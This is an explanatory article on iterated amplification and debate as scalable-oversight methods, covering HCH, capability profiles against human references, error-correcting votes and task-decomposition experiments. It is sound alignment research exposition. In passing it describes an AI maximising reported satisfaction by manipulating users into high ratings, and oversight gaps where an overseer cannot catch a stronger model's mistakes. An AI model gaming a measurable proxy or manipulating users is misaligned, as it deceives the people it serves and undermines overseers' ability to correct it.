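# Where AI systems built by amplification or debate would exceed or fall short of human performance

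## Amplification, debate and what "human level" means for them

Iterated amplification and debate are methods for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge on their own. Researchers at OpenAI described both in 2018. In iterated amplification, a person works through a hard question with help from many copies of an AI model, and the model then learns from the team's answers. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person picks the winner. Both are part of scalable oversight, which studies how a weaker supervisor can train or check a stronger system.

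A system built by amplification or debate would surpass people early at some kinds of work and late, or perhaps never, at others. Predicting which requires examining the parts of each method and deciding which humans to compare the system with.

### Work that nobody can grade

To train a model, a developer needs some signal of how well it is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A computer can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or tell good driving from bad. They call tasks such as designing a city's transit system "beyond human scale", because no single person can produce the design or take in enough information to grade one, and evidence of how well it worked arrives ten years later. Developers usually work around this by rewarding something measurable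 that tends to go along with the real goal, but this becomes risky once the model gets good at increasing that measure. For example, a system that maximises users' reported satisfaction may manipulate them into giving high ratings.

The difficulty also arises in much smaller tasks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the examples of a person trying to grade a move by the Go program AlphaGo, and of a contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the same problem in current systems, which developers now train for autonomous software engineering and new mathematical research. As the tasks get broader, automatic checks capture less of what matters, and many tasks have no precise description to check against.

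The proposed remedies are still mostly at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using these oversight protocols in production. Evidence about the protocols therefore comes from theory and from experiments on their individual parts.

The overseer is the person whose judgments supply the training signal. In both amplification and debate, the overseer has AI help. Shah and colleagues' target is for this help to make the overseer's feedback as good as that of a person who understood all of the AI's reasons for its output and had unlimited time to reflect on them.

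### Amplification and distillation

Amplification means using many calls to a weak agent to get better answers than one call gives. Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), illustrated it in *Capability amplification* with the question of whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. Suppose that a system A, when asked directly, answers that it does not know. A person with twenty seconds and access to A can still work out the answer. The person asks A how to quantify solubility, and A replies that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. Christiano calls the person working with A under this time limit A⁺. A⁺ answered a question that A could not, although A supplied every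 fact and the person only chose the questions and did one division.

Christiano and colleagues write the general case as Amplify^H(X), where H is the human and X is the current model. H picks sub-questions, copies of X answer them, and H combines the results. To compare two transit designs, H might ask which would be more useful, which would cost more and what could go wrong with each, and each of these questions splits further. The splitting does not have to be efficient. If ten copies of X together do only 10% better than one copy, X can still learn from the team's answers.

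But the team is slow and expensive, so distillation trains one fast model to reproduce the team's answers or to earn reward based on the team's judgments. Iterated amplification alternates amplification and distillation, with each newly trained model becoming the helper in the next round. Part of H's job can also be automated. In the 2018 implementation, a second model learned to predict which sub-questions H would ask and how H would combine the answers, which spared H most of the work.

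The experiments in that paper show the mechanism at toy scale. In one task, X is given a fixed rule for shuffling 64 items and must say where an item ends up after *k* shuffles. To get the result of 16 shuffles, H asks X where the item lands after 8, and then where an item starting from *that* position lands after 8 more. At first X answers at random, and H can work out only two or three shuffles by looking up single steps. Once X has learned those answers, H can work out seven shuffles with X's help. Once X has learned the answers up to seven, they can reach fifteen, and so on up to 63, with the number roughly doubling each round.

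On five tasks of this sort, iterated amplification learned almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls for help with splitting questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. This is decent evidence that distillation and iteration can work together without training going badly wrong. But a hand-written program took the place of H, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results provide no evidence on whether humans can split up interesting real-world tasks.

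The factored cognition hypothesis holds that many small pieces of work, each done without knowledge of the whole, can add up to hard thinking. Its idealized form is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", which Christiano described in 2016. In HCH, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it *if Hugh had the machine*, so each Hugh can consult further Hughs. If every Hugh asks ten sub-questions and the tree stops at three levels, 111 Hughs work briefly on the problem. If every Hugh passed the question down unchanged, the chain would never end and no one would do any work, so each must either answer or pass on an easier question.

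Nobody could build HCH at full size, but it is useful as a limit. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano argues that repeated amplification, under some simple assumptions, converges towards a fixed point very similar to HCH, and that the procedure cannot produce any capability this fixed point lacks.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game instead of a team. Two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each agent for winning.

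"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees a single line of argument, in which each side has picked what it takes to be its best reply, rather than a survey of beaches, prices and climates. An agent that abandons its answer midway loses. If Alice switches to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska.

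Debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They hope debate will work like Go, where a novice cannot assess a superhuman program's move but can watch two copies of the program play out the game and then count the score. After training, the agents can answer questions without debating.

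Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that much everyday use of AI has the same structure, with a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

Amplification and debate may do well on different kinds of questions. Amplification should do well when someone can split a question into parts and combine the answers. Debate doesn't require the judge to split the question, and should do well when a wrong answer contains a flaw that the opponent can find and the judge can recognise.

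### Which human, with how much time

A capability profile records, for each domain *d*, the difference between the system's performance and that of a human reference:

$$\Delta(d) = S(d) - R(d)$$

The difference is positive where the system is ahead. The formula is simple, and most of the difficulty is in choosing *R*, because the result can change even when A⁺ stays the same. On the salt question, A⁺ probably beats a person with twenty seconds and no reference books. If that person has a search engine, the result is closer to a draw. A chemist who happens to remember the two figures gives the same answer as A⁺, but sooner.

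Researchers compare AI with quite different groups of people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "cognitive profile" across ten faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system's score in each faculty is the share of a human sample that it outperforms. The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. Shah and colleagues plan for systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

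The choice of reference group matters in practice. A system that reads contracts better than 60% of all adults is above the median of Burnell and colleagues' sample, but it is of no use to a law firm. A specialist standard compares the system with a different human in every domain, so "human level everywhere" describes something no single person has ever achieved. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, describing an argument about what should count as general intelligence, notes that no individual can do every cognitive task. In that argument, the evidence is instead graded in tiers, from basic literacy and adequate conversation up to olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving.

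Averaging scores across domains does not solve this problem. *A Definition of AGI* scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of its standard, and described both progress and a "jagged" pattern, strong on knowledge and very weak on storing long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that such an average lets an excellent result in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. These missing abilities are of particular interest for amplification and debate.

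Time and cost need more care here than in ordinary testing. Burnell and colleagues measure response speed separately and would test each system as a whole, including its built-in tools. They concede that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on the harness around it, which is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. In amplification, the harness is the method, and it uses extra time and extra calls to get better answers. X after a single call and H working for a day with a thousand copies of X are therefore different systems with different profiles, and the fair comparison for the larger one may be a firm rather than a person. The claim that a system is at human level in some domain has no definite truth value until someone specifies the person, the time budget, the tools and the cost.

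### When does an amplified system pass a person?

Issa Rice, who keeps a public wiki of notes on AI safety and other subjects, ran into this problem while trying to understand iterated amplification. Rice had assumed that a model trained to copy a human would perform at about human level, and that further rounds would improve it. Christiano corrected this, saying that the first distilled agent would be better than people in some respects and worse in others, as existing AI systems are, and so would not be "basically human" in any sense. Rice then asked at what stage the system becomes at least as good as people at nearly everything, what holds the first agent back, and how later agents escape that limitation.

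*My understanding of how IDA works*, a page on Rice's Issawiki, describes the stages of iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). At first Hugh rates the agent's actions by himself. Then copies of the first agent assist him, which amounts to giving him a little more time to think. After enough rounds, the assistants are better than Hugh at inventing sub-questions, answering them and rating actions. From then on, Hugh hardly matters except as the authority on his own preferences.

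The page also records a puzzle. If copying an amplified team can eventually produce a model that does everything a person can, why not copy the person directly? Rohin Shah, later lead author on the 2025 AGI safety report, had told Rice that this would be possible but expensive. A developer can either improve the teacher or gather more examples from the same teacher, and Shah expected that alternating the two would achieve the same result far more efficiently.

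Shah's main answer to Rice was a deliberately simple model that ignores distillation and the amount of computing required. The first agent, A₀, is Shah himself with one day to think. Each round of amplification doubles his thinking time, so A_t gives the answers he would give after $2^t$ days. The reference for comparison is Rice with one day to think.

At t = 0 the agent is already ahead on questions about Berkeley's culture and behind on questions about Wikipedia's. Shah and Rice have different information and are good at learning different things. With enough days, Shah could learn Wikipedia's culture too, but it would take him much longer than it takes Rice.

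The model becomes more informative with a number for each domain. Let $\tau_d$ be the days that Shah needs to match Rice's one-day answers in domain *d*. The agent draws level at the first round for which $2^t \geq \tau_d$, which for $\tau_d$ above one day means

$$t_d = \lceil \log_2 \tau_d \rceil$$

The values of $\tau_d$ below are made up for illustration, and so are the second and fourth domains.

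| Domain | Days needed | t = 0 (1 day) | t = 3 (8 days) | t = 6 (64 days) | t = 13 (8,192 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley culture | under 1 | ahead | ahead | ahead | ahead |
| A card game that Rice plays well | 5 | behind | ahead | ahead | ahead |
| Wikipedia culture | 50 | behind | behind | ahead | ahead |
| A skill Rice has practised since childhood | 5,000 | behind | behind | behind | ahead |

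Shah suggested that t = 13 might be an upper bound. It corresponds to about 22 years, roughly as long as Rice had been alive, so the agent would have about as much time to answer one question as Rice had had to learn everything.

By the time the agent reaches human level in the last domain, it has been ahead on Berkeley for thirteen rounds, so it does not resemble a person at any value of *t*. The logarithmic scale also makes late domains look closer than they are. The childhood skill takes a hundred times as long as Wikipedia culture, but the agent reaches human level in it only seven rounds later. If someone paid for all the thinking time directly, those seven rounds would multiply the cost by 128, which is why the real proposal needs distillation. The round at which the agent reaches human level also depends on the reference chosen. If Rice gets a week, and Shah still needs fifty times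 as long as Rice, that round moves from t = 6 to t = 9 for Wikipedia culture.

The model leaves out a good deal, and the omissions affect some domains more than others. A person thinking for 64 days remembers on day 64 what they learned on day 2, whereas an amplified system consists of many workers who each work briefly and see only a fragment of the task. Treating the two as equivalent assumes the factored cognition hypothesis. If the equivalence fails for some ability, $\tau_d$ may be infinite there, a barrier Christiano calls an obstruction. Distillation in practice adds further distortions, because a network's skills depend partly on what its training data happened to cover.

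Thinking for longer also does not tell anyone what happened at a meeting they missed, so Shah's example works only if his extra days include reading and asking around. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI's advantage over people is likely to lie less in computation than in facts about the world that people have not learned. If so, a system built from a language model would start with very different results from Shah's. It might well be ahead on Wikipedia culture at t = 0, since Wikipedia's editors argue in public text, and behind on whatever people in Berkeley know but never write down. The system would still pass human level at different times on different subjects, but in a different order.

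### What the profile is for

Christiano wanted a safe method that could keep up with AI trained less carefully. If an amplified system lags in a commercially or militarily useful domain, developers will be tempted to use something else there, even if the system performs well on average. Comparing it with human specialists in each domain gives a first indication of where they would be tempted, though a direct comparison with rival AI systems would be better evidence.

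A profile of the overseer can also show where oversight is likely to be weak. In Rice's account of amplification, the overseer always stays ahead of the agent in training because it can use many copies of the previous agent. But in a domain where many copies do no better than one, the overseer has little or no advantage over the model it is supposed to correct, and mistakes can pass into the next round. In debate, oversight is weak in domains where the judge cannot tell a sound rebuttal from one that is merely clever. The worrying combination is a system far better than people at, say, designing weapons and an overseer that is poor at recognising when the system should have stopped and asked.

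## What improves when a task is split among many short-lived workers

In amplification, the overseer stays more capable than the model by using many copies of it. The size of this advantage varies greatly between tasks, and following one question through the procedure shows where it comes from.

### One question, taken apart

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a test case from Ought, the lab that built the AI research assistant Elicit. The task was to determine whether a clinical trial used a placebo from the paper reporting it. Elicit's existing method ranked the paper's paragraphs by relevance, and a language model then answered from the top paragraph alone. It was right on 71% of 48 test papers. In all 14 failures, the trial did have a placebo, and the ranking had missed the passage that stated this most clearly.

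The team then split the question into many smaller ones of the form "was there a placebo, according to this paragraph?" The model answered each in a separate call. A recombination step weighed the answers, which sometimes contradicted each other, and gave a verdict. A second branch checked which groups the trial had divided its patients into and whether any of them looked like a placebo group. Accuracy rose to 98%.

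Nearly all of the gain came from asking about every paragraph. The branch about patient groups, which is closer to how an expert would reason, added almost nothing. A crude keyword search scored 94%, so the split system did better mainly because it read the whole paper, and this question required little reasoning. Describing the placebo was harder because papers scatter the details. Splitting that task raised the score from 25% to 65% on 20 papers, while the keyword search scored 10%.

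### How the work grows

If every worker asks *b* sub-questions and the tree has *d* levels below the top, the number of workers is

$$N = 1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1}$$

With *b* = 10 and *d* = 2, this gives the 111 Hughs of the HCH example. With *d* = 5, it gives 111,111. If each of them works for twenty minutes, together they do about 37,000 hours of work, or about 18 years of full-time work for one person. Workers on the same level can work simultaneously, so the whole process might take two hours. But the worker at the top reads only ten short answers, so whatever the 100,000 workers at the bottom found can reach the top only through those ten.

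The extra work can bring more total thinking time, wider reading or repeated checking, which help with different tasks. More thinking time lets workers follow up considerations that one person in a hurry would skip. Wider reading helps when the answer is spread over more text than one worker can take in, as with the placebo. Repeated checking means asking several workers the same question and comparing their answers. This catches slips but adds no new information. All three draw on the same compute budget, and asking every question three times at least triples the computation. Discussion among the workers adds more. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) puts the total at about *nk* model calls for *n* agents taking *k* turns each, multiplied by *d* if they debate for *d* rounds.

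In principle, many short-lived workers can together solve very long problems, even though each can hold only a limited amount of text. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) considers a model that hands sub-tasks to fresh copies of itself and gets back only their results. If each copy can hold an amount of text *S*, the system can solve any problem that needs up to $\exp(O(S))$ steps of computation, so a small increase in each copy's memory multiplies the number of steps the system can handle. This proves that a suitable split exists but gives no method for finding it, and real workers make mistakes.

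### Compounding errors and how votes repair them

If a task has *s* steps that must all be right, and each step is done by a worker who is right with probability *p* independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^s$. When each worker is right 99% of the time, a task of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.37 and one of 1,000 steps with probability 0.00004. Language models seem to fail in roughly this way on long, exact tasks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit algorithm to follow and found that the decline in accuracy with length fitted an accumulation of small random errors rather than a breakdown in reasoning.

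Splitting the task does not cure this by itself, but it makes a cure affordable. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, put the same small step to fresh copies of a model until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead has *k* more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right for wrong gives a sequence in which the rival wins, and this mirror image is less likely by a factor of $(p/(1-p))^k$. Since that factor is the same for every sequence, it is also the odds of the right answer winning:

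$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Raising this to the power *s* gives the chance of finishing the whole task without an error. For *p* = 0.99 and one million steps:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance that a given step goes wrong | Chance of a million steps without error | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
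| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 0.36 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.99 | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead, *k*, from 3 to 4 increases the cost by a third and turns a probable failure into a near-certain success. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a billion steps would need *k* = 5 for a 90% chance of success.

Voting works only if the pieces are small. If each call had covered 1,000 steps, nearly every answer would contain an error, the errors would be in different places, and the votes would almost never agree. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost would rise about 23,000-fold.

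They tested the method, called MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests by other researchers, leading reasoning models could solve it with five or six disks, but their accuracy collapsed with more. MAKER used a small model, gpt-4.1-mini. Each call gave the model the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the position after it. The program threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words), because such answers tended to come from calls in which the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

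A lead of three votes was enough for the system to make every move correctly because the model's error rate was closer to one in a thousand than one in a hundred. One awkward step took 18 rounds of voting.

A person solving the puzzle at one move a second without sleep would need twelve days and would surely make a mistake. A person with a laptop could write a short program to solve it in minutes. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, and say they chose the puzzle to test the ability to carry out a plan separately from the ability to devise one. They supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. MAKER is therefore strong evidence about one part of amplification, reliably carrying out a known division of a task, but very little evidence about finding such a division.

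### When the same step fails every time

Voting also requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step, not just on average. If a worker is right only 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of choosing the right answer to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to 2%. Two runs of gpt-4.1-mini over the same 10,000 Hanoi steps got no step wrong in both, so its errors there were close to random. Errors on other puzzles are less random.

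Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried much the same method on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of *n* pieces swap places along a line. The puzzle takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves, or only 195 for *n* = 13. With the strategy in the prompt and a required lead of three votes, o4-mini solved 76% of runs at *n* = 11, 16% at *n* = 12 and none at *n* = 13. It made almost no errors on most steps, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time and kept giving the same wrong answer, so extra votes only reinforced the mistake. Oddly, GPT-5.2 with voting solved 96% of runs at *n* = 16 but none at *n* = 15.

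Splitting worked for a million easy moves but failed for 195 moves that included a few hard ones, so a task's length is a poor guide to whether splitting can handle it. Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to split the task less. Where the votes on a single move disagreed, their system had the model play out eight moves ahead, starting from the current position and from the one before, and took its votes from those longer sequences. This lets the model reverse a move that it sees lead to a contradiction. The change raised o4-mini's score from 0% to 76% at *n* = 13. They also found that different models fail on largely different steps, which suggests that a mixed panel might outvote mistakes that copies of one model would all repeat.

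### Summaries and scientific papers

Votes are easy to count when answers are moves in a puzzle. In *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, a survey of methods that spend extra computation on each answer, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out that ordinary majority voting needs answers to match exactly, so it struggles with small differences in wording. A model can instead pick the most consistent of several long answers, but that still assumes common answers tend to be correct.

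OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reported an early large test of splitting on such material. It used versions of GPT-3 that could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, a tiny part of a novel. A fixed program cut the book into passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized batches of those summaries, and so on until there was a single summary of the book. The model also saw summaries of what came earlier, which gave it some context. People trained it by writing summaries and choosing between pairs of them at every level. Labelling was feasible because nobody had to read a whole book for each judgment. Doing so would have made each data point more than 50 times as expensive.

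For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries got a 6 just over 5% of the time and a 5 just over 15% of the time. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but their average was much higher. The model's summaries contained many of the right events but read more like a list than an account of a story.

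Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the individual pieces of work behind them, because mistakes at each level passed upwards. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The wider chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the worker saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A vote would probably not have helped, since other copies reading the same passage would be likely to make the same mistake. These models are now very old, and the ratings don't show how well current systems summarize, but any worker that sees only a fragment can still misread it.

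Ought's other tests, which used models current in 2023 and ordinary scientific papers, had more success. Splitting the task and selecting passages better raised accuracy from 53% to 70% on whether patients had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers. The original weakness was again in reading. When the old method wrongly reported that a paper did not mention adherence, it had always picked the wrong paragraph. Adding steps did not reliably help. Accuracy on the adherence question fell from 61% to 54% with an extra step that looked over all the selected passages together and discarded the unnecessary ones.

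In these tests, a human developer worked out how to split the tasks by running the system, looking for the step that had failed and revising it, with the correct answers available. Developers won't have correct answers to check against on the tasks amplification is meant for.

### Helpers with short memories

In 2026 several groups worked on getting models to split tasks themselves. An agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps, can launch sub-agents, each starting with an empty context window (the text a model can take in at once). This is close to automating the human's part in amplification.

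Part of the benefit is that each worker has less text to read. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave models olympiad mathematics problems either alone or after a long stretch of Shakespeare. With the Shakespeare added, gpt-oss-120b's score fell from 74% to 64%, and it wrote half as much reasoning. The models recognised the plays as irrelevant, but they were less likely to check an answer once they had one. Irrelevant text nearby does not usually make a person worse at algebra. So when fresh contexts improve on a single long one, some of the gain only makes up for a weakness of language models and should not be counted as progress past human level.

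In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide when to delegate and what to ask for. Their cleanest test was an invented crafting game, in which an item's ingredients may themselves have to be made from other ingredients. With 8,000-token context windows, agents that could delegate solved 95% of tasks, while single agents solved 24%. On the hardest tasks, which had longer chains of ingredients than any in training, delegating agents solved 88% and single agents solved none. Memory limits explain only part of this gap, since single agents with context windows large enough for everything still solved only 20% of the hardest tasks, compared with 88% for delegating agents.

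However, on hard tasks that both kinds of agent solved, the delegating agents took 694 steps on average, compared with 252 for the single agents. They still finished in less than half the time because most helpers ran in parallel. On web research questions, where each search depends on what the last one found, the delegating agents got 40% right, compared with 24% for the single agents, but took about 18 times as long. They had also received feedback on every sub-task during training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting tasks.

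Models have to learn to delegate, and a weak one can do worse with help. In *HERMES*, Li, Goswami and colleagues (2026) gave competition mathematics problems to a small model, Qwen3-4B, with an 8,000-token context window. It got 37.1% right alone, but only 16.2% when it could call on up to six copies of itself. Two much stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, did at least as well with helpers as without. Li and colleagues then trained the small model on when and what to delegate. Its score with helpers rose to 47.3%, while its score alone hardly changed. The untrained model got 41.8% with a single window as large as all seven combined, so trained delegation helped more than a larger window did. When the helpers could also call on helpers, the score rose to 55.6%.

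After this training, the model split ordinary competition problems into parts less often than before, and it often used its second round of delegation to check the results of the first. Repeated attempts and checks seem to have helped more on these problems than splitting them into parts. On a set of scientific questions unlike its training problems, however, the trained model with helpers scored 24.1%, practically the same as the untrained model working alone. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) also reports that models have little natural tendency to split up their material sensibly, and that trial and error on a modest computing budget was too weak to teach them, so its developers had to begin with worked examples.

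*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against splitting. It tested systems on questions that require chaining several facts and gave each system the same number of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, a single agent got 39.0% right, a chain of workers 37.6%, and a team working on separate sub-questions 34.2%, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. The split systems scored higher only at 100 tokens, where the models barely reason.

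Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything that a single agent sees, and *M* the messages that workers pass on after reading *C*. Since the messages depend on nothing else that bears on the answer, the information they carry about it cannot be greater:

$$I(Y;M) \leq I(Y;C)$$

Passing notes can lose information and cannot create it, but this is less damaging to amplification than it seems. The inequality concerns what someone *could* work out from *C* given unlimited ability, and ignores the effort required. A chess position contains all the information needed to find the best move, but finding it is still hard. The argument also assumes that the single agent makes full use of everything in front of it. Tran and Kiela expect splitting to catch up when the agent doesn't, and Rodionov and colleagues found that it often doesn't. Tran and Kiela's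 experiment does show that, on questions that fit comfortably in one context window, much of the apparent benefit of teams comes from using more computation. This doesn't count against amplification, because its purpose is to use more computation.

### When splitting should beat a person

Splitting a task should let a system outperform a person when the person is limited by time, the amount to read or occasional slips, and when each worker can do its part from what it has been told. Suppose the task is to search 10,000 documents for every one that reports a certain fact. At ten minutes per document, this would take a person about ten months. If the person got 0.5% wrong, they would make 50 errors. A model that gets 3% wrong at random would make 300 errors in one pass. If it instead judged each document repeatedly until one answer led by three votes, it would make fewer than one error on average.

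Now suppose that 1% of the documents mislead the model every time. Writing *h* for that share, the error rate after voting is roughly

$$h + (1-h)\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k$$

and however large *k* becomes, *h* remains. The system makes 100 errors, twice as many as the person, although it still finishes months earlier. Whether it passes the person on accuracy depends on whether its *systematic* error rate is below the person's total error rate. A one-off accuracy score doesn't reveal this, because it mixes the two kinds of error. Running the same items several times and counting those that fail every time gives a much better idea.

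Someone also has to work out how to split the task. Meyerson and colleagues wrote their split in advance, Ought's developers found theirs by trial and error, and Li and colleagues' model learned from problems with known answers. A system facing a new kind of problem may have none of these advantages, and then a person who sees how to approach it can beat any number of workers who don't.

The parts of a task that cannot be split also limit performance. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) used an ordinary program for the exact parts of a 3D-editing task, such as working out which object a request refers to. This raised a tiny model's score on that part from 5% to 91%, level with the best commercial models. The models still had to name unlabelled shapes themselves, and their scores ranged from 67% for the smallest to 100% for the largest. That test had only nine shapes, but the result fits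 the expectation that once the divisible work is nearly free of error, the indivisible work determines how the system compares with a person.

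## Abilities that may not survive being split up

In the 3D-editing task, nobody could split up the step where the model had to recognise a shape, but that step was a small part of the work. In other work, such as understanding a theory or judging what a long text implies, the part that can't be split up may be most of the job. Adding workers would not help with that part, and a system built by amplification could remain permanently worse than people at such work.

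### Reachability and obstructions

In *Capability amplification*, Christiano formalizes this idea. A policy is any rule for turning inputs into outputs, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of policies that developers can run efficiently, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can compute. $A \succeq B$ means people would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation likely to come up. As before, A⁺ is what someone can do by using A many times within a time limit. A policy C is *reachable* from A if $A^+ \succeq C$, or if A can reach some policy B in $\mathcal{A}$ that can itself reach C. Ideally, the chain could start from a policy that does nothing, whose first amplification is a person working alone.

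An *obstruction* divides $\mathcal{A}$ into a lower group and an upper group, such that no amplification of a policy in the lower group is as good as any policy in the upper one. The dividing line can be a score in a single domain. Suppose that the system starts below some level $\ell_d$ in domain *d*, and that amplification never lifts a score past that level. Then after any number of rounds

$$\Delta(d) \leq \ell_d - R(d)$$

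where *R(d)* is the human reference. If $\ell_d$ is below *R(d)*, the system never catches up. It may face a ceiling like this in one domain and none in the next.

Chris Leong, commenting on Christiano's essay, pointed out that a worse policy sometimes amplifies better than a good one, so reaching C may require first adopting a policy that looks worse. A chain of policies leading to C can exist without anyone having a method for finding it, so real developers may get stuck well below the theoretical limit.

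Christiano uses an artificial example to show that obstructions to amplification can exist. Suppose his brain contains a random function *f* that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn the value of *f* for a string is for him to take in the string at one bit per second and report the result. If the amplification procedure lasts *N* seconds (86,400 for a one-day limit), he has time for strings of up to *N* bits. His helpers face the same limit because everything they know about *f* came from him. The whole team can therefore only guess the value for a string of *N* + 1 bits, and further rounds of amplification don't help.

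How much this matters depends on what *f* contains. If it contains only noise, the system loses nothing of value. If it contains details of what Christiano cares about, he thinks a system could manage for a while with simpler ideas, such as avoiding anything terrible and staying under human control. The bad case is when *f* contains knowledge of how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a rival AI with that knowledge would outcompete the amplified system.

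### A textbook that none of its authors understands

Christiano's more realistic example is a group writing a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Each person has one day to work and has never encountered calculus. It may be impossible for any of them to learn the theory in a day. If so, the group has to write the book without anyone in it understanding the subject.

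Some of the work can be split up. One person can check a line of algebra, and another can check that a symbol in chapter 9 matches its definition in chapter 2. In Christiano's more elaborate schemes, the workers also share a large memory, run programs on its contents and pass along references to material they have not read. He has suggested that even a theory could be divided among several people, with one responsible for constraint A, another for constraint B, and a third working with "whatever satisfies both".

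Writing the sentences is harder. To choose an analogy for curved space, an author needs to know where the analogy breaks down and what a student is likely to misunderstand. Either one worker has to know both things, or the workers need a procedure that produces the right sentence even though none of them does. Christiano doesn't offer such a procedure. He thinks the most interesting obstacle to study is concepts that are slightly too complicated for any one worker.

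Language models are now trained on many textbooks on relativity, so they start with far more knowledge of it than the imagined authors in Christiano's example. A comparable test for a system built from such models would be to explain a theory that nobody has written up and that takes more text to learn than one model can hold at once.

### Can ordinary thinkers add up to a brilliant one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put a similar case to Christiano in 2018. He imagined people who know arithmetic and can barely learn algebra in their single day, and asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. He chose this example because he could think of no everyday analogy that would explain the method well enough for someone to use it in a design.

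The team could certainly do it by running an artificial intelligence by hand, because every computer program consists of simple steps that people can carry out by following rules. But somebody would have to find the right program first. The workers' good intentions would also stop mattering, because none of them could tell whether the program was doing something good or something terrible. Yudkowsky's objection therefore concerns trust as well as ability, and showing that a huge tree *can* solve a problem would answer only the part about ability.

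Christiano replied that people with little time would still converge on good enough answers, and that he and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about how far thinking can be split up. He hoped to find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and then run the experiment. He argued elsewhere, in discussing calculus, that people can distribute anything they can write down formally. Intuition mostly helps a mathematician get more quickly to results they could reach by following formal rules, and amplification is well suited to replacing speed with more work.

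Christiano conceded more about skills that exist only in someone's brain. Suppose a person has learned a task through years of practice, and can use the skill only when faced with the kind of input they practised on. Workers who each see a fragment of that input cannot recover the skill. They have to learn the task from scratch, and if the skill reflects facts about the world, they have to collect those facts. He finds this acceptable, because he wants a system that handles new data well and does not need it to contain everything a particular person knows. But he does need a person who had *never* practised the task to be able to work it out with enough helpers.

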